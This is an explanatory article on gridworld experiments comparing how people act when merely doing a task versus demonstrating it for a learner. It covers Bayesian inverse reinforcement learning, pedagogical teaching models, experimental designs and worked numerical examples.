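# Showing versus doing: gridworld experiments on how people demonstrate a task when they are teaching it

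## Doing a task, showing a task, and inferring rewards from behaviour

Showing-versus-doing experiments are cognitive science studies of how people change their behaviour when someone else is learning from it. A participant moves a marker around a small board on a computer screen and wins or loses points depending on where it lands. Some participants are only trying to score points. Others also know that a partner will watch their moves to work out which parts of the board are good and which are bad. The experimenters compare the two sets of moves and test how much a watcher can learn from each. The work matters for the psychology of teaching and for building programs that learn what people want by watching them.

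Here is a board of this kind, cut down to eight squares:

| white | orange | purple | white |
|---|---|---|---|
| START | white | white | GOAL |

White squares are worth 0 points. Reaching the goal earns 10 points and ends the round. Each of the two colours is either safe (0 points) or dangerous (minus 2 points every time the marker enters a square of that colour). If the player knows that both colours are safe, the efficient path is three moves to the right along the bottom row. But the same path would be efficient if orange, purple or both were dangerous, so a watcher who sees it learns almost nothing about the colours.

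If the player has a partner who will later have to cross a different board with the same colours, the player might go right, up onto orange, across to purple, down again and right into the goal. This route takes five moves instead of three and earns the same 10 points, but it is a much better lesson. Someone who cared about points would have little reason to step on the orange and purple squares if they were dangerous.

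Do people take the second kind of path when they are teaching? Does a human or program watching them learn more from it? If so, how large is the difference, and does it hold for all colours, tasks and people, or only some?

Most of the evidence comes from three papers from one research programme. *Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) introduced the comparison with two tasks: the goal task, about where the reward is, and the coloured-tile task, about which colours are safe. *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018) proposed a new model of the teacher and showed the recorded coloured-tile moves to new human observers. *Communication in action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2021) brought this material together in a journal article and added the jumper task, in which special tiles can carry the marker over dangerous ones. All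 three papers use the same set of coloured-tile demonstrations, so they are not three independent tests.

### How a player who only wants points chooses

Researchers call a board like this a gridworld. Mathematically, it is a small Markov decision process, which consists of a list of states (the squares), the actions available in each, a rule for where each action leads, a reward function and a discount factor. The reward function sets how many points each square, or each kind of square, is worth. With two colours that can each be safe or dangerous, there are four possible reward functions; the real coloured-tile task has three colours and therefore eight. The discount factor, γ, is between 0 and 1 and makes later points count for less, which captures a preference for getting to the goal quickly.

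A policy is a rule that gives, for every square, the probability of each move. To find a good one, a player needs to know what each move is worth, including everything that follows from it. This is the Q-value. It is the total of discounted points that the player can expect after making move *a* from square *s* and playing perfectly from then on. On a board without chance events,

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

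where *s′* is the square that the move leads to, *R(s′)* is the points for entering it, and nothing more follows once the marker enters the goal.

Suppose the marker is on the white square just to the right of START and γ is 0.9. Moving right leaves it one step from the goal, so the 10 points arrive on the second move and the Q-value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Moving up onto orange leaves it three steps away, so the Q-value is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 if orange is safe and 2 less, 5.29, if orange is dangerous. Moving back to START also has a Q-value of 7.29.

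A perfect player would go right every time. People are not perfect players, and a model that gives zero probability to every mistake breaks down at the first one. So the standard move is to assume a mostly rational player, who picks better moves more often and worse ones occasionally. The softmax rule (also called a Boltzmann policy) does this:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp\{Q^*(s,a)/\lambda\}}{\sum_{a'} \exp\{Q^*(s,a')/\lambda\}}$$

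The number λ sets how sloppy the player is. As λ approaches 0 the player always takes the best move, and as it grows very large the player moves at random. (In the 2016 paper Ho and colleagues call λ an inverse temperature, which may confuse readers from other fields. It behaves as a plain temperature, and the 2018 paper uses that word.) With λ at 1, the three moves from that white square come out as follows:

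| Move | Q-value if orange is safe | Probability | Q-value if orange is dangerous | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, towards the goal | 9 | 73% | 9 | 83% |
| Up, onto orange | 7.29 | 13% | 5.29 | 2% |
| Left, back to START | 7.29 | 13% | 7.29 | 15% |

### Working backwards from moves to rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL, runs this in the other direction. The observer sees the moves and infers the reward function, on the assumption that the moves roughly maximise it. The Bayesian version starts with a list of candidate reward functions and a prior probability *P(R)* for each. After a demonstration *j*, meaning the recorded sequence of positions and moves, Bayes' rule gives

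$$P(R \mid j) = \frac{P(j \mid R)\,P(R)}{\sum_{R'} P(j \mid R')\,P(R')}$$

*P(j | R)* is the probability that a player with reward function *R* would make exactly the moves in *j*. Under the softmax rule, it is the product of the probabilities of the individual moves.

Suppose the observer starts at 50–50 on whether orange is safe, and sees the marker step up onto it. Before rounding, the table's probabilities for that step are 0.133 if orange is safe and 0.020 if it isn't. The equal priors cancel, so the new probability that orange is safe is 0.133 / (0.133 + 0.020), or about 87%. If the marker goes right instead, the same calculation gives 0.734 / (0.734 + 0.830), or about 47%. The other two moves of the straight path are equally probable whether or not orange is safe, so an observer who watches the whole efficient path finishes at 47%, slightly below where they started, even though orange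 is in fact safe.

How much the observer's belief changes depends on how careful they think the player is. If λ is halved to 0.5, the same step onto orange raises the observer's belief that orange is safe to 98%, because a more careful player would be even less likely to step onto a dangerous square by mistake.

However, the formula doesn't allow for a player who steps onto orange in order to communicate something about it. It can only treat the step as a small mistake, of a kind that is more common when it carries no penalty. On this board the inference still points in the right direction, but it is based on a wrong explanation of why the player moved.

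Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) usually assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally, as if nobody were there to learn. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) calls this assumption "demonstration-by-expert". It counts the softmax version as a variation on the same assumption, since a noisy expert still isn't trying to teach. In the paper's example, someone who makes coffee efficiently while a robot watches teaches it poorly, because an efficient person has no reason to show where the spare supplies are or explain what to do about a pot left too long on the heating plate.

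An observer, whether a person or a program, who makes this assumption is a literal observer. A pragmatic observer assumes instead that the demonstrator is choosing moves in order to teach. These terms, used in the 2021 paper, come from the study of language. In 2018 the same group used "naïve" and "sophisticated". Ho and colleagues give the example of a friend who says they ate some of the pizza in the refrigerator. This is literally true even if the friend ate all of it, but the listener concludes that some is left, because a friend who wanted to be informative and had finished it would have said "all".

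The same thing can happen on the board. If the marker steps up onto orange, comes straight back down and goes on to the goal, a literal observer sees two oddly wasted moves. A pragmatic observer can explain them as a way of showing that orange is safe, and can also infer that purple may not be, since a teacher who knew that purple was safe would probably have walked over it too. The pragmatic observer still uses Bayes' rule, but *P(j | R)* is now the probability that a *teacher* would make those moves, which requires a model of the teacher. The programme has produced two such models, one in which the teacher picks whole paths and one in which the teacher plans move by move.

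### Where the question came from

The idea that teachers choose their evidence, and that this choice can be expressed as a probability, came from work on teaching by example. Ho and colleagues' 2016 paper illustrates it with someone teaching the concept "even numbers". The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} are both correct, and three random draws with replacement from a finite list of even numbers would be equally likely to produce either one in the order shown. But a learner who saw only the first would probably conclude that the concept was "the number 2". A helpful teacher picks the second because it rules out more wrong answers.

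Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, supplied the formula. A teacher who wants to convey hypothesis *h* chooses the data *d* with probability

$$T(d \mid h) = \frac{L(h \mid d)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{x} L(h \mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

where *L(h | d)* is the learner's belief in *h* after seeing *d*, and the sum runs over every set of examples *x* that the teacher could have shown. Examples that would lead the learner to the right answer therefore get chosen more often. The exponent α says how hard the teacher tries. At 0 the teacher picks at random among the examples that fit the concept, at very high values only the best example will do, and at 1 the teacher picks examples in proportion to how well they work. Shafto and colleagues kept it at 1 throughout.

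Their appendix works through a small example in which the concept is an unbroken segment on a line and the teacher may label two positions as inside or outside it. Suppose the line has three positions and the segment covers them all. Labelling both ends as "inside" leaves only one possible segment, so the learner is certain of the answer. Labelling one end and the middle leaves two, so the learner's belief in the right one is 0.5. The teacher can make this weaker choice in two ways, using either end. With α at 1, the teacher therefore labels the two ends with probability 1 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5), or one half, compared with one third under random choice. With α at 2, the probability is two thirds. In the full model, the learner then allows for the teacher's helpfulness, the teacher allows for that, and so on until the probabilities stop changing.

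People seem to teach roughly like this. Shafto and colleagues asked 18 students to teach someone the position of a rectangle by marking points. After adjusting for area, 87% of the points they placed inside it were in the corners.

Demonstrating a task, however, differs from giving examples of numbers or points. A teacher loses nothing by saying "202" instead of "2", but a detour across a gridworld takes extra moves and sometimes loses points. Also, unlike a word, a step to the right has no dictionary meaning to help an observer interpret it.

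Here the programme borrowed from research on how people read each other's actions. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, argued that people explain behaviour by inferring the goals and beliefs that would have produced it, assuming that others pursue their goals more or less rationally given what they believe. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, had already used this approach in a simple simulated world to infer an agent's goal and predict what it would do when its surroundings changed. This is Bayesian IRL proposed as a theory of human minds, and it explains how an observer can interpret actions without a dictionary of their meanings. When a player who wants points steps onto orange, the observer can infer what the player must have known to take that step, and a teacher can exploit this inference.

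The third source is robotics. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed treating the interaction between a person and a robot as a cooperative game. Both score according to the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is. This gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, even though the rules don't require either, and the person's best strategy is generally not what an expert would do alone. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later solved larger versions of the game and found teaching in the solutions. But the human in those solutions is an idealised player whose moves are computed by optimisation, whereas the participants in the gridworld experiments were real people, who get tired, have their own ideas about what makes a good lesson, and were playing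 for about two cents a point.

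## Designing the grids, instructions and payoffs

In the goal task, a teacher has to show which of three possible goals on the board, marked %, # and &, holds the reward. Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay, and analysed 59 of them because some data for one person were lost. Everyone played the same nine rounds in the same order, with the reward at each location three times. A player heading for & can go up and then right, or right and then up. The routes are equally short, so a teacher can choose the clearer one without extra moves.

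The weakness of this task is that a partner who sees the marker finish on & knows where the reward is, whatever route the marker took. The experiment can therefore test whether people choose a clearer path when they don't need to, but it can't test whether the clearer path changes what the partner finally believes.

The coloured-tile task removes this problem, because reaching the goal doesn't show what the colours are worth. The goal is worth 10 points, white squares are worth 0, and orange, purple and cyan squares are each worth either 0 or minus 2. (In the 2016 paper, the 10 points are 5 for the goal tile and 5 for finishing the round.) The values of the three colours vary independently, which gives eight possible reward functions. Each participant played one test round with each function, always with the same layout and starting square. Sixty people took part, but two people's data were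 lost to a recording error, leaving 29 in each condition.

The jumper task, which Ho and colleagues added in 2021, is about how the board works rather than what its squares are worth. The marker starts at the bottom centre. It gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step and 10 for each red square. Green jumper tiles are worth nothing, but a marker that steps off one may move two squares instead of one and so clear a red square in between. This happens three times in four with strong jumpers and one time in four with weak ones. All the jumpers in a round have the same strength. Each of the eight grids appeared once with strong jumpers and once with weak ones, for 16 rounds per person. Of the 80 participants, 39 were in the Do condition and 41 in the Show condition.

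| | Goal task | Coloured-tile task | Jumper task |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the partner has to learn | Which of 3 locations holds the reward | Which of 3 colours are safe | Whether jumpers are strong or weak |
| Possible answers | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Cost of an extra step | None | None | 1 point |
| Cost of a bad square | None | 2 points | 10 points |
| Test rounds per person | 9 | 8 | 16 |
| People analysed | 59 | 58 | 80 |

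### Why the lesson has to carry over to another board

Ho and colleagues point out that their own method can separate showing from doing only if there is something to learn that applies beyond the present board. If the partner in the coloured-tile task were going to play exactly the same board, the best lesson would be the efficient path, because the partner could copy it move for move and collect the full 10 points without knowing anything about the colours. Showing and doing would then look the same, even among excellent teachers.

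Colours work well for this because someone who learns that orange is safe can use that fact on any grid with orange squares. So the experimenters told Show participants that their partner would use the lesson on a new grid. In the jumper task, the partner doesn't need a new grid because their job is to say whether the jumpers are strong or weak.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human*, describe two ways to reward a person who teaches a robot by demonstration. In the first, the robot goes on to act, and the person and the robot both score whatever it earns. In the second, the robot states its best guess at the reward function, and both score according to how accurate the guess is. The coloured-tile task follows the first and the jumper task follows the second.

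The choice of payoff affects what is worth teaching. A partner who is about to cross a board with no purple squares loses nothing by being wrong about purple. Show participants didn't know what the new board would look like, so teaching all three colours was safest, but a participant who taught only two may have been making a reasonable bet rather than teaching badly. Paying for correct answers rules out that interpretation.

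For the coloured-tile task to work, the experimenters also had to tell Show participants that their partner could not see the points. If the partner could see them, the best way to teach would be to step once on every colour, losing 2 points for each dangerous one, so that the partner could tell from the score which colours were dangerous. With the points hidden, the partner has to work out what the demonstrator knows from where the demonstrator chooses to go.

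### Training and instructions

Everyone trained before learning which condition they were in. In training for the goal task, they had to find the reward without being told where it was. The coloured-tile training was longer and came in eight pairs of rounds, one pair for each reward function, in random order. In the first round of each pair, participants learned which colours were safe by stepping on them and watching their points. In the second, they had to apply what they had learned to a new arrangement of the same colours, without feedback. Training for the jumper task consisted of 16 exploration grids on which trying a jumper always risked landing on red. After each grid, participants said whether the jumpers were strong or weak and won or lost 50 points on the answer.

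Besides teaching the controls, this training puts every future demonstrator in the learner's position. A person who has crossed eight new boards using what they knew about orange, purple and cyan has a good idea of what a partner will need. The jumper training uses the same question, for the same stake, that the partner will later face. This makes the experiments a favourable test of teaching, because people who demonstrate something in daily life often learned it long ago and may have forgotten what a beginner doesn't know.

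The training could also make the Do group's paths less efficient. Those participants had just spent eight rounds stepping on coloured squares to see what would happen, and some of that habit might last into the test. Both groups had the same training, so this can't create a difference between them by itself.

During the test, both groups knew what the Show group had to teach. In the goal task, the Do group read "The reward is at location X" and the Show group read "Show your partner that the reward is at location X". In the coloured-tile task, the Do group read which colours were safe, and the Show group read the same list after the words "Show your partner that". Show participants also knew that another person would watch their moves and need to know the colours. Neither group saw a running score, though participants could work it out from the safe colours. In the jumper task, both groups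 knew whether the jumpers were strong or weak, and the Show group also knew that a partner would watch and then have to say which they were.

### Who earned what

The goal task has the least satisfactory payment scheme. Do participants earned a bonus for each correct goal they reached. Show participants earned nothing for reaching the goal themselves, and their bonus depended on how well a randomly matched partner did after seeing their moves. The Show group therefore had a reason to teach but lacked the Do group's direct incentive to do the task, and either difference could explain why the two groups' paths differ, if they do.

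In the coloured-tile task, Show participants earned their own points plus their partner's. Everyone received $1.00 plus 2 cents a point. Eight perfect test rounds were worth 80 points, or $1.60, to a participant in either group. A Show participant could hope to double that if the partner's boards also had a goal worth 10 points. This is a much better comparison because the Show group had the same reasons to play well as the Do group, plus the chance to earn from their partner's points.

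Ho and colleagues paid each Show participant what they would have earned if their partner had done as well as possible. This avoided penalising people for a careless partner, but it also meant that good and bad teachers received the same bonus for their teaching. The incentive to teach well therefore depended on what participants believed about their partner, and a participant who doubted that the partner existed had no such incentive.

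The jumper task again combined the two kinds of reward. A Show participant's own path counted toward the score, and the partner's answer added or removed 50 points.

### The price of a detour

In the goal and coloured-tile tasks, participants usually lose no money by teaching. On the eight-square board from the introduction, the route over two safe colours earns the same 20 cents as the straight path, but takes two more key presses.

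The models penalize the detour's extra steps through the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, the value that Ho and colleagues used in 2018 for a player who is only doing the task, the straight path is worth 9.80 points at the start and the detour 9.61. The 0.19-point difference represents impatience. It did not affect participants' pay, although people who do online jobs for a fixed base payment have their own reasons to finish quickly.

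Free detours make teaching easy to detect, since even a person who cares very little about the partner may as well take one. But a path over every safe colour shows only that the participant was willing to teach, not how much they would give up to do it. Free detours also have no natural stopping point, because a participant who has crossed orange and purple once can keep crossing them without losing money. Some of the recorded paths ran to more than 25 steps. The models have the same problem. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the 2016 paper, found it unsatisfactory that the model needed a built-in preference for short sequences to match the coloured-tile data.

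Demonstrators can show that a colour is safe by stepping on it, without losing points, but they can only teach that a colour is dangerous by staying away from it. Stepping on a dangerous colour loses 2 points, and an observer who can't see the score would probably take it as a sign that the colour was safe. But staying away looks the same as having no reason to go there.

In the jumper task, a player can lose points by teaching. Suppose the marker is on a jumper tile with a red square directly ahead and a white one beyond it. A successful jump loses 1 point for the step. A failed jump lands on red, which loses another 10 points, plus 1 for the extra step to get off. Jumps fail ¼ of the time with strong jumpers and ¾ of the time with weak ones, so the average loss from failure is 11 × ¼ = 2.75 points with strong jumpers and 11 × ¾ = 8.25 with weak ones. If a risk-free route to the goal is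 between three and eight moves longer than a successful jump, a player who only wants points should jump when the jumpers are strong and walk when they are weak. An observer who sees that player attempt the jump can infer that the jumpers are probably strong, even if the attempt fails.

If the safe route is only one move longer, the points-only player should take it in both cases. A teacher with strong jumpers might still jump to show confidence in them, which loses 2.75 − 1 = 1.75 more points on average than taking the safe route. The teacher gains 50 points if the partner answers correctly and loses 50 otherwise, so the jump makes up for this loss if it raises the partner's chance of being right by just 1.75 percentage points.

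The penalty for each step also gives people a reason to stop. Suppose the partner ignores the teacher's intentions and just counts how often the jumpers carry the marker two squares. With no jumps, the partner guesses, and the teacher's expected gain is 0. After one jump the partner is right 75% of the time, and the teacher's expected gain is 25 points. This rises to 84% and 34 points after three jumps, and to 90% and 40 points after five. The fourth and fifth jumps together add only about 5 points, and each takes at least one step, often more if the marker has to move back to a jumper, so a sensible teacher would stop around then.

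### What the Show instruction bundles together

The Do and Show groups differ in at least four ways. Show participants have an audience, believe they have more money at stake, read the word "show" in every round, and have a partner who lacks information they could supply. The experiments are about the last difference, but we can't tell from a simple comparison of the two groups which difference changed the paths.

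Some of the alternative explanations are weaker than others. An audience can make people self-conscious or more careful, and extra money can make them concentrate, but neither gives them much reason to walk over orange and purple in particular. If anything, someone who wants to look competent in front of a stranger should take the shortest route.

The wording is a bigger problem, because it could produce the behaviour that the theory predicts. A participant who reads "Show your partner that the safe colors are orange and cyan" might touch an orange square and a cyan square, as if pointing at items on a list, without needing to think about what the partner will infer. Statistical checks that the Show paths aren't random would not rule this out, since pointing isn't random either.

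The experimenters could easily test this by listing the dangerous colours instead of the safe ones. A participant working through the colours named in the sentence would then tend towards the dangerous tiles, while one thinking about the partner's beliefs would still walk over the safe ones.

A fuller solution is to add the ingredients one at a time:

| Condition | Someone watches | Partner's points are added | Partner needs the information | The word "show" appears |
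|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do | No | No | No | No |
| Watched by a partner who already knows the colours | Yes | No | No | No |
| The same, with the partner's points added | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Partner doesn't know the colours, plain wording | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Show | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each row differs from the one above it in a single respect. The fourth row is the most important. If people there take the same detours as in the full Show condition, then the word "show" isn't needed to produce them. If they also differ from people in the third row, where the partner already knows the colours, then the detours depend on the partner's need for information. With 29 people per row, this would take 145 participants, but it would need more because the differences between neighbouring rows are likely to be smaller than that between the top and bottom rows.

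Other research on demonstration has compared conditions that differ less sharply. Herberg, Saylor and colleagues (2008), in *Audience-Contingent Variation in Action Demonstrations for Humans and Computers*, had people demonstrate in every condition and varied only the audience. This holds the instruction to demonstrate constant, so any difference must come from the audience. Trujillo, Simanova and colleagues (2018), in *Communicative intent modulates production and comprehension of actions and gestures*, compared a more communicative setting with a less communicative one. A gridworld version could vary whether the partner already knows all three colours, two, one or none. If people are teaching, their detours should go to the colours the partner doesn't know.

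### A checklist for a new study

1. The reward space should be ambiguous. Before recruiting anyone, the experimenter can list the efficient paths, feed each one to a literal observer and see what the observer believes at the end. If the answer is already close to certain, as it is when the marker stops on the correct goal, there is nothing left for a teacher to add. The space shouldn't be too small either. With two possible answers, as in the jumper task, a partner who learns nothing is still right half the time.

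2. There should be more than one efficient path. Milli and Dragan give a neat example in which a robot knows that the pavement is fine to walk on but isn't sure about the grass. If grass is allowed and both routes are equally good, a person who is only walking somewhere uses each half the time, while a teacher always takes the grass. An observer who starts at 50–50 and sees an ordinary walker choose the pavement ends up at one in three that grass is allowed. Seeing the walker on the grass settles the matter. Ties like this reveal whether people want to teach when it costs them nothing.

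3. Some detours should have a price, and the price should vary. None of the three tasks changed the cost of a step from one round to the next. A version with steps at 0, 1 and 3 points would show how quickly teaching falls off as it becomes more expensive, and would measure how much people care about informing a partner in the same units as the rest of their score. The cost has to apply to both groups, or the Do group will have a different reason to be efficient.

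4. The lesson should face a test on a board that the demonstrator hasn't seen. The coloured-tile participants heard that their partner would play a new grid, but when Ho and colleagues later showed the recordings to real observers, they asked them to label each colour safe or dangerous. Labelling is a good measure of belief. Playing the new grid would also show whether the belief is useful, and it would match what the demonstrators had in mind. Several different demonstration boards would help too, since the coloured-tile results all come from one layout.

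5. The observer should be real, and the demonstrator's bonus should depend on what that observer learns. Sumers and colleagues built an interactive teaching task with live learners to compare demonstration with language, so this is practical online. It costs more and some partners will be inattentive, which adds noise to the payments. One compromise is to collect the demonstrations first, show each to several observers, and pay the demonstrator according to the average. This also removes the need to tell participants about a partner whose performance will make no difference to their pay.

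## Predicting how a teacher's path should differ

Almost any difference between the Do and Show groups could be interpreted as teaching unless researchers first predict what a good teacher would do. The programme uses two models to make this prediction. In the 2016 trajectory model, the teacher chooses a whole path based on what an observer would conclude from it. In the belief-planning model, from 2018 and 2021, the teacher chooses each move by weighing the points it earns against what it teaches.

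### Choosing a whole path

Ho and colleagues build the trajectory model in three steps. The first, doing, is the softmax player from the introduction. The probability of a whole path *j* is the product of the probabilities of its moves:

$$P_{\text{Doing}}(j \mid R) = \prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t, R)$$

The second step, observing, is the literal observer's use of Bayes' rule. Ho and colleagues assume that the observer starts with the same probability for every reward function, so the priors cancel and the observer's final belief *B* is

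$$B(R \mid j) = \frac{P_{\text{Doing}}(j \mid R)}{\sum_{R'} P_{\text{Doing}}(j \mid R')}$$

The third step is showing. The teacher knows the true reward function, works out what the observer would believe after each possible path, and favours the paths that would leave the observer most confident of the truth:

$$P_{\text{Showing}}(j \mid R) = \frac{B(R \mid j)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{x} B(R \mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

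where the sum runs over every path *x* that the teacher could take. This is Shafto and colleagues' teaching formula with paths in place of examples, except that the reasoning stops after one round: the teacher thinks about an observer who thinks about a doer.

A marker can keep moving around a board indefinitely, so there are infinitely many possible paths. The program therefore limits the length of paths and keeps only those that a doer with at least one of the candidate reward functions might plausibly take. For the goal task, Ho and colleagues set the maximum length at four moves and the minimum probability at one in a million.

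### A board with two goals

The supplement to the 2016 paper proves that a teacher and a doer can differ even when every path ends at a goal. The board for the proof is tiny:

| X | white | Y |
|---|---|---|
| white | START | white |

If the reward is at X, the player can reach it in two moves by going left and then up (the outer path) or up and then left (the inner path). A doer who wants to reach X is at least as likely to take the outer path as the inner one.

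A doer who wants to reach Y might end up at X by mistake. The inner path to X contains only one mistake, the final step left, because going up is a sensible first move towards Y. The outer path is a less likely accident because it starts with a step away from Y and then goes into the wrong goal.

So the inner path is weaker evidence for X, because someone heading for Y might have taken it too. The observer's belief in X is higher after the outer path, and raising both beliefs to the same positive power α keeps them in the same order. The teacher therefore prefers the outer path, even if a doer has no preference. Ho and colleagues' proof holds both for the softmax rule and for a player who usually makes the best move but moves at random a fixed share of the time.

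In a made-up example, a doer whose goal is X takes each path to X with probability 0.40. A doer whose goal is Y ends up at X by the outer path with probability 0.02 and by the inner path with probability 0.10. The observer's belief that the goal is X is then 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.02) = 0.95 after the outer path to X and 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) = 0.80 after the inner one. Because the board is symmetrical, that belief is 0.05 after the outer path to Y and 0.20 after the inner one.

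| Path, when the reward is at X | Doer | Observer's belief in X | Teacher, α = 1 | Teacher, α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer path to X | 40% | 95% | 48% | 70% |
| Inner path to X | 40% | 80% | 40% | 29% |
| Inner path to Y | 10% | 20% | 10% | 0.03% |
| Outer path to Y | 2% | 5% | 2% | almost 0 |

(The doer's column leaves out 8% for longer paths, which the proof ignores.)

The ratio of the outer path's probability to the inner path's is 1.19 to the power α. With α at 1, each path's probability is its belief divided by 2, the sum of the four beliefs, and the teacher only slightly prefers the outer path. With α at 5, the teacher takes the outer path more than twice as often as the inner one.

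On a bigger board, α also has to be higher to offset the number of mediocre paths. If one path leaves the observer certain and a hundred others leave a belief of 0.5, a teacher with α at 1 picks the best path only about 2% of the time (1 out of 1 + 50). With α at 20, the teacher picks it almost every time. This makes it difficult to interpret α as a measure of how hard people try to teach, since the same value has different effects on boards with different numbers of paths.

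The table also shows a flaw in the model. With α at 1, the teacher goes to the wrong goal about 12% of the time. The doer in this example does so just as often, but a doer's mistakes are slips, which become rarer with more care. The teacher's formula has no term for the points the teacher wins or loses, so points matter only through what the observer expects a doer to do. If two paths would leave the observer with the same belief, the model makes them equally likely, even if the teacher scores 10 points lower on one.

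Raising α to 5 eliminates the paths to the wrong goal, but only because those paths also happen to teach poorly. On a board where the path that teaches best earns much less reward, a higher α would make the teacher choose that path more reliably, however much reward was lost.

### Planning for points and beliefs together

In 2018, Ho and colleagues reintroduced the points. In the belief-planning model, the teacher tracks which square the marker is on and what the observer currently believes, and every move can change both.

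The observer chooses between candidate descriptions of the board, written *M*. Each one includes a reward function and a rule for where moves lead. After seeing the marker make move *a* from square *s* and arrive at *s′*, a literal observer updates as follows:

$$b_{t+1}(M) \propto P_{\text{Doing}}(a \mid s, M)\; T(s' \mid s, a, M)\; b_t(M)$$

The first factor is the probability that a doer would choose this move if *M* were true. The second is the probability that the move would have this result. The second factor makes no difference on boards without chance events, but it matters in the jumper task.

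The teacher then scores each move by its points plus a bonus for teaching:

$$R_{\text{Show}} = R(s') + \beta\,\big[\,b_{t+1}(M^*) - b_t(M^*)\,\big]$$

where *M\** is the true description. The weight β (κ in the 2018 paper) is the number of points that the teacher would give up to take the observer from certainly wrong to certainly right. If it is 0, the teacher is just a doer.

The rest of the calculation is the same as for a doer. The teacher works out the value of each move, including everything that follows from it, and picks better moves more often. But the values now depend on both the square and the belief. Beliefs vary continuously, so there are infinitely many combinations of the two, and Ho and colleagues approximate them with a finite set. The 2021 version covers only the beliefs likely to arise during play.

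This fixes the problem on the two-goal board. Suppose the right goal is worth 10 points, the wrong goal is worth 0, and β is 10. The observer's belief in the right goal starts at 0.5, so the outer path to X is worth 10 + 10 × (0.95 − 0.50) = 14.5 points and the inner path is worth 13. The paths to Y are worth −3 and −4.5. The teacher still prefers the clearer route to X, but now also has a strong reason to finish there.

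There is a limit to how much teaching can be worth. Without discounting, the gains in belief along a path cancel out except for the first and last terms:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \beta\,\big[\,b_{t+1}(M^*) - b_t(M^*)\,\big] = \beta\,\big[\,b_T(M^*) - b_0(M^*)\,\big]$$

In the coloured-tile task, the observer starts with a belief of 1/8 in the true reward function. With β at 10, a teacher can therefore earn at most 10 × (1 − 1/8) = 8.75 points by teaching. Stepping on a dangerous tile loses 2 points, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the observer's final belief in the truth by more than 0.2. The teacher gains nothing by misleading the observer first and correcting them later, because the points lost in misleading them cancel the points gained in correcting them.

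Discounting makes early rises in belief count more than later ones, but it doesn't raise the limit. Ho and colleagues' 2018 simulations used a discount factor of 0.9 for showing and 0.99 for doing. At 0.9, a rise in belief on the fifth move counts 66% as much as the same rise on the first.

The eight-square board from the introduction shows how the two motives trade off. Orange and purple are both safe, and an observer who knows nothing gives this a probability of 25%. If the observer makes the same assumptions about a doer as in the introduction, the straight path along the bottom row lowers that probability slightly, to 22%, while the detour over both colours raises it to 69%. Both paths earn 10 points, so with β at 10 and no discounting, the straight path is worth 9.7 points to the teacher and the detour is worth 14.4.

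A showing discount of 0.9 makes the delay matter more, shrinking the 10 points for the goal to 8.1 on the straight path and 6.6 on the detour. Adding the discounted gains in belief gives totals of 7.9 and 10.3, so the detour still scores higher. A teacher who cares less about the observer, with β below about 3.9, should walk straight to the goal and would look exactly like a doer.

Ho and colleagues list several other advantages of this model over the trajectory model. The teacher doesn't need a list of complete paths, so the model can handle long, repetitive demonstrations. It also works on boards where chance affects where a move leads. And because it gives a probability for each move a teacher might make, a pragmatic observer can use it to interpret the teacher's moves.

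### Clearer routes and more colours

In the goal task, the simplest prediction is about routes of equal length. A player who sets off for & by moving right could just as well be heading for #, so the model predicts that teachers will go up first more often than doers. When the reward is at #, the model predicts no difference between the two groups. This makes # a useful check, because if teachers simply moved more oddly everywhere, they would probably differ from doers there too.

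In the coloured-tile task, a doer should step on a safe colour only if it lies on an efficient path. A teacher gains by visiting several safe colours, because each gives the observer information about a different colour. Ho and colleagues call this "targeted variability", meaning that the path varies more, but only in ways that inform the observer. When they simulated both kinds of player in 2021, the teachers generally spent a larger share of their moves on coloured tiles and spread their visits more evenly across the colours. The size of the difference depended on which colours were safe, as one would expect, since a teacher can't visit several safe colours when there is only one.

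A teacher can also help to show that a colour is dangerous by stepping onto a safe colour next to it and then turning back. On the eight-square board, a player standing on orange can reach the goal in three moves either by going back down to white or by going on through purple. If purple is safe, a doer has no reason to prefer either route. So when the marker steps onto orange, turns back and continues along the bottom row, the literal observer's belief that purple is dangerous rises from 50% to 65%, compared with only 53% after a straight walk along the bottom row.

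### Staying on colours and going in loops

The models also predict that teachers will stay on safe coloured tiles when a white route would do just as well. A doer who knows the colour is safe has no preference between the two routes, but one who knows it is dangerous takes the white route, apart from occasional mistakes. Each extra step on the colour is therefore more evidence that it is safe.

The number of extra steps worth taking depends on how careful the observer thinks players are. In the 2018 simulations, the doer had a softmax temperature of 0.08, which means it made almost no mistakes. If an observer knew this, one step onto a coloured tile would convince them that the colour was safe. But the simulated teacher assumed that the observer expected a doer with a temperature of 3.0. Given two equally short routes, such a player would take the coloured one 50% of the time if it were safe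 and 34% of the time if stepping on it lost 2 points. One step would then raise the observer's confidence that the colour is safe from 50% to only 60%, and it would take six steps to get past 90%.

Ho and colleagues chose these temperatures to make the simulated paths resemble people's. The general tendency to linger on safe colours follows from the model, but the amount of lingering in the simulations partly reflects that choice, so its match with human behaviour is weaker evidence for the model than it may seem.

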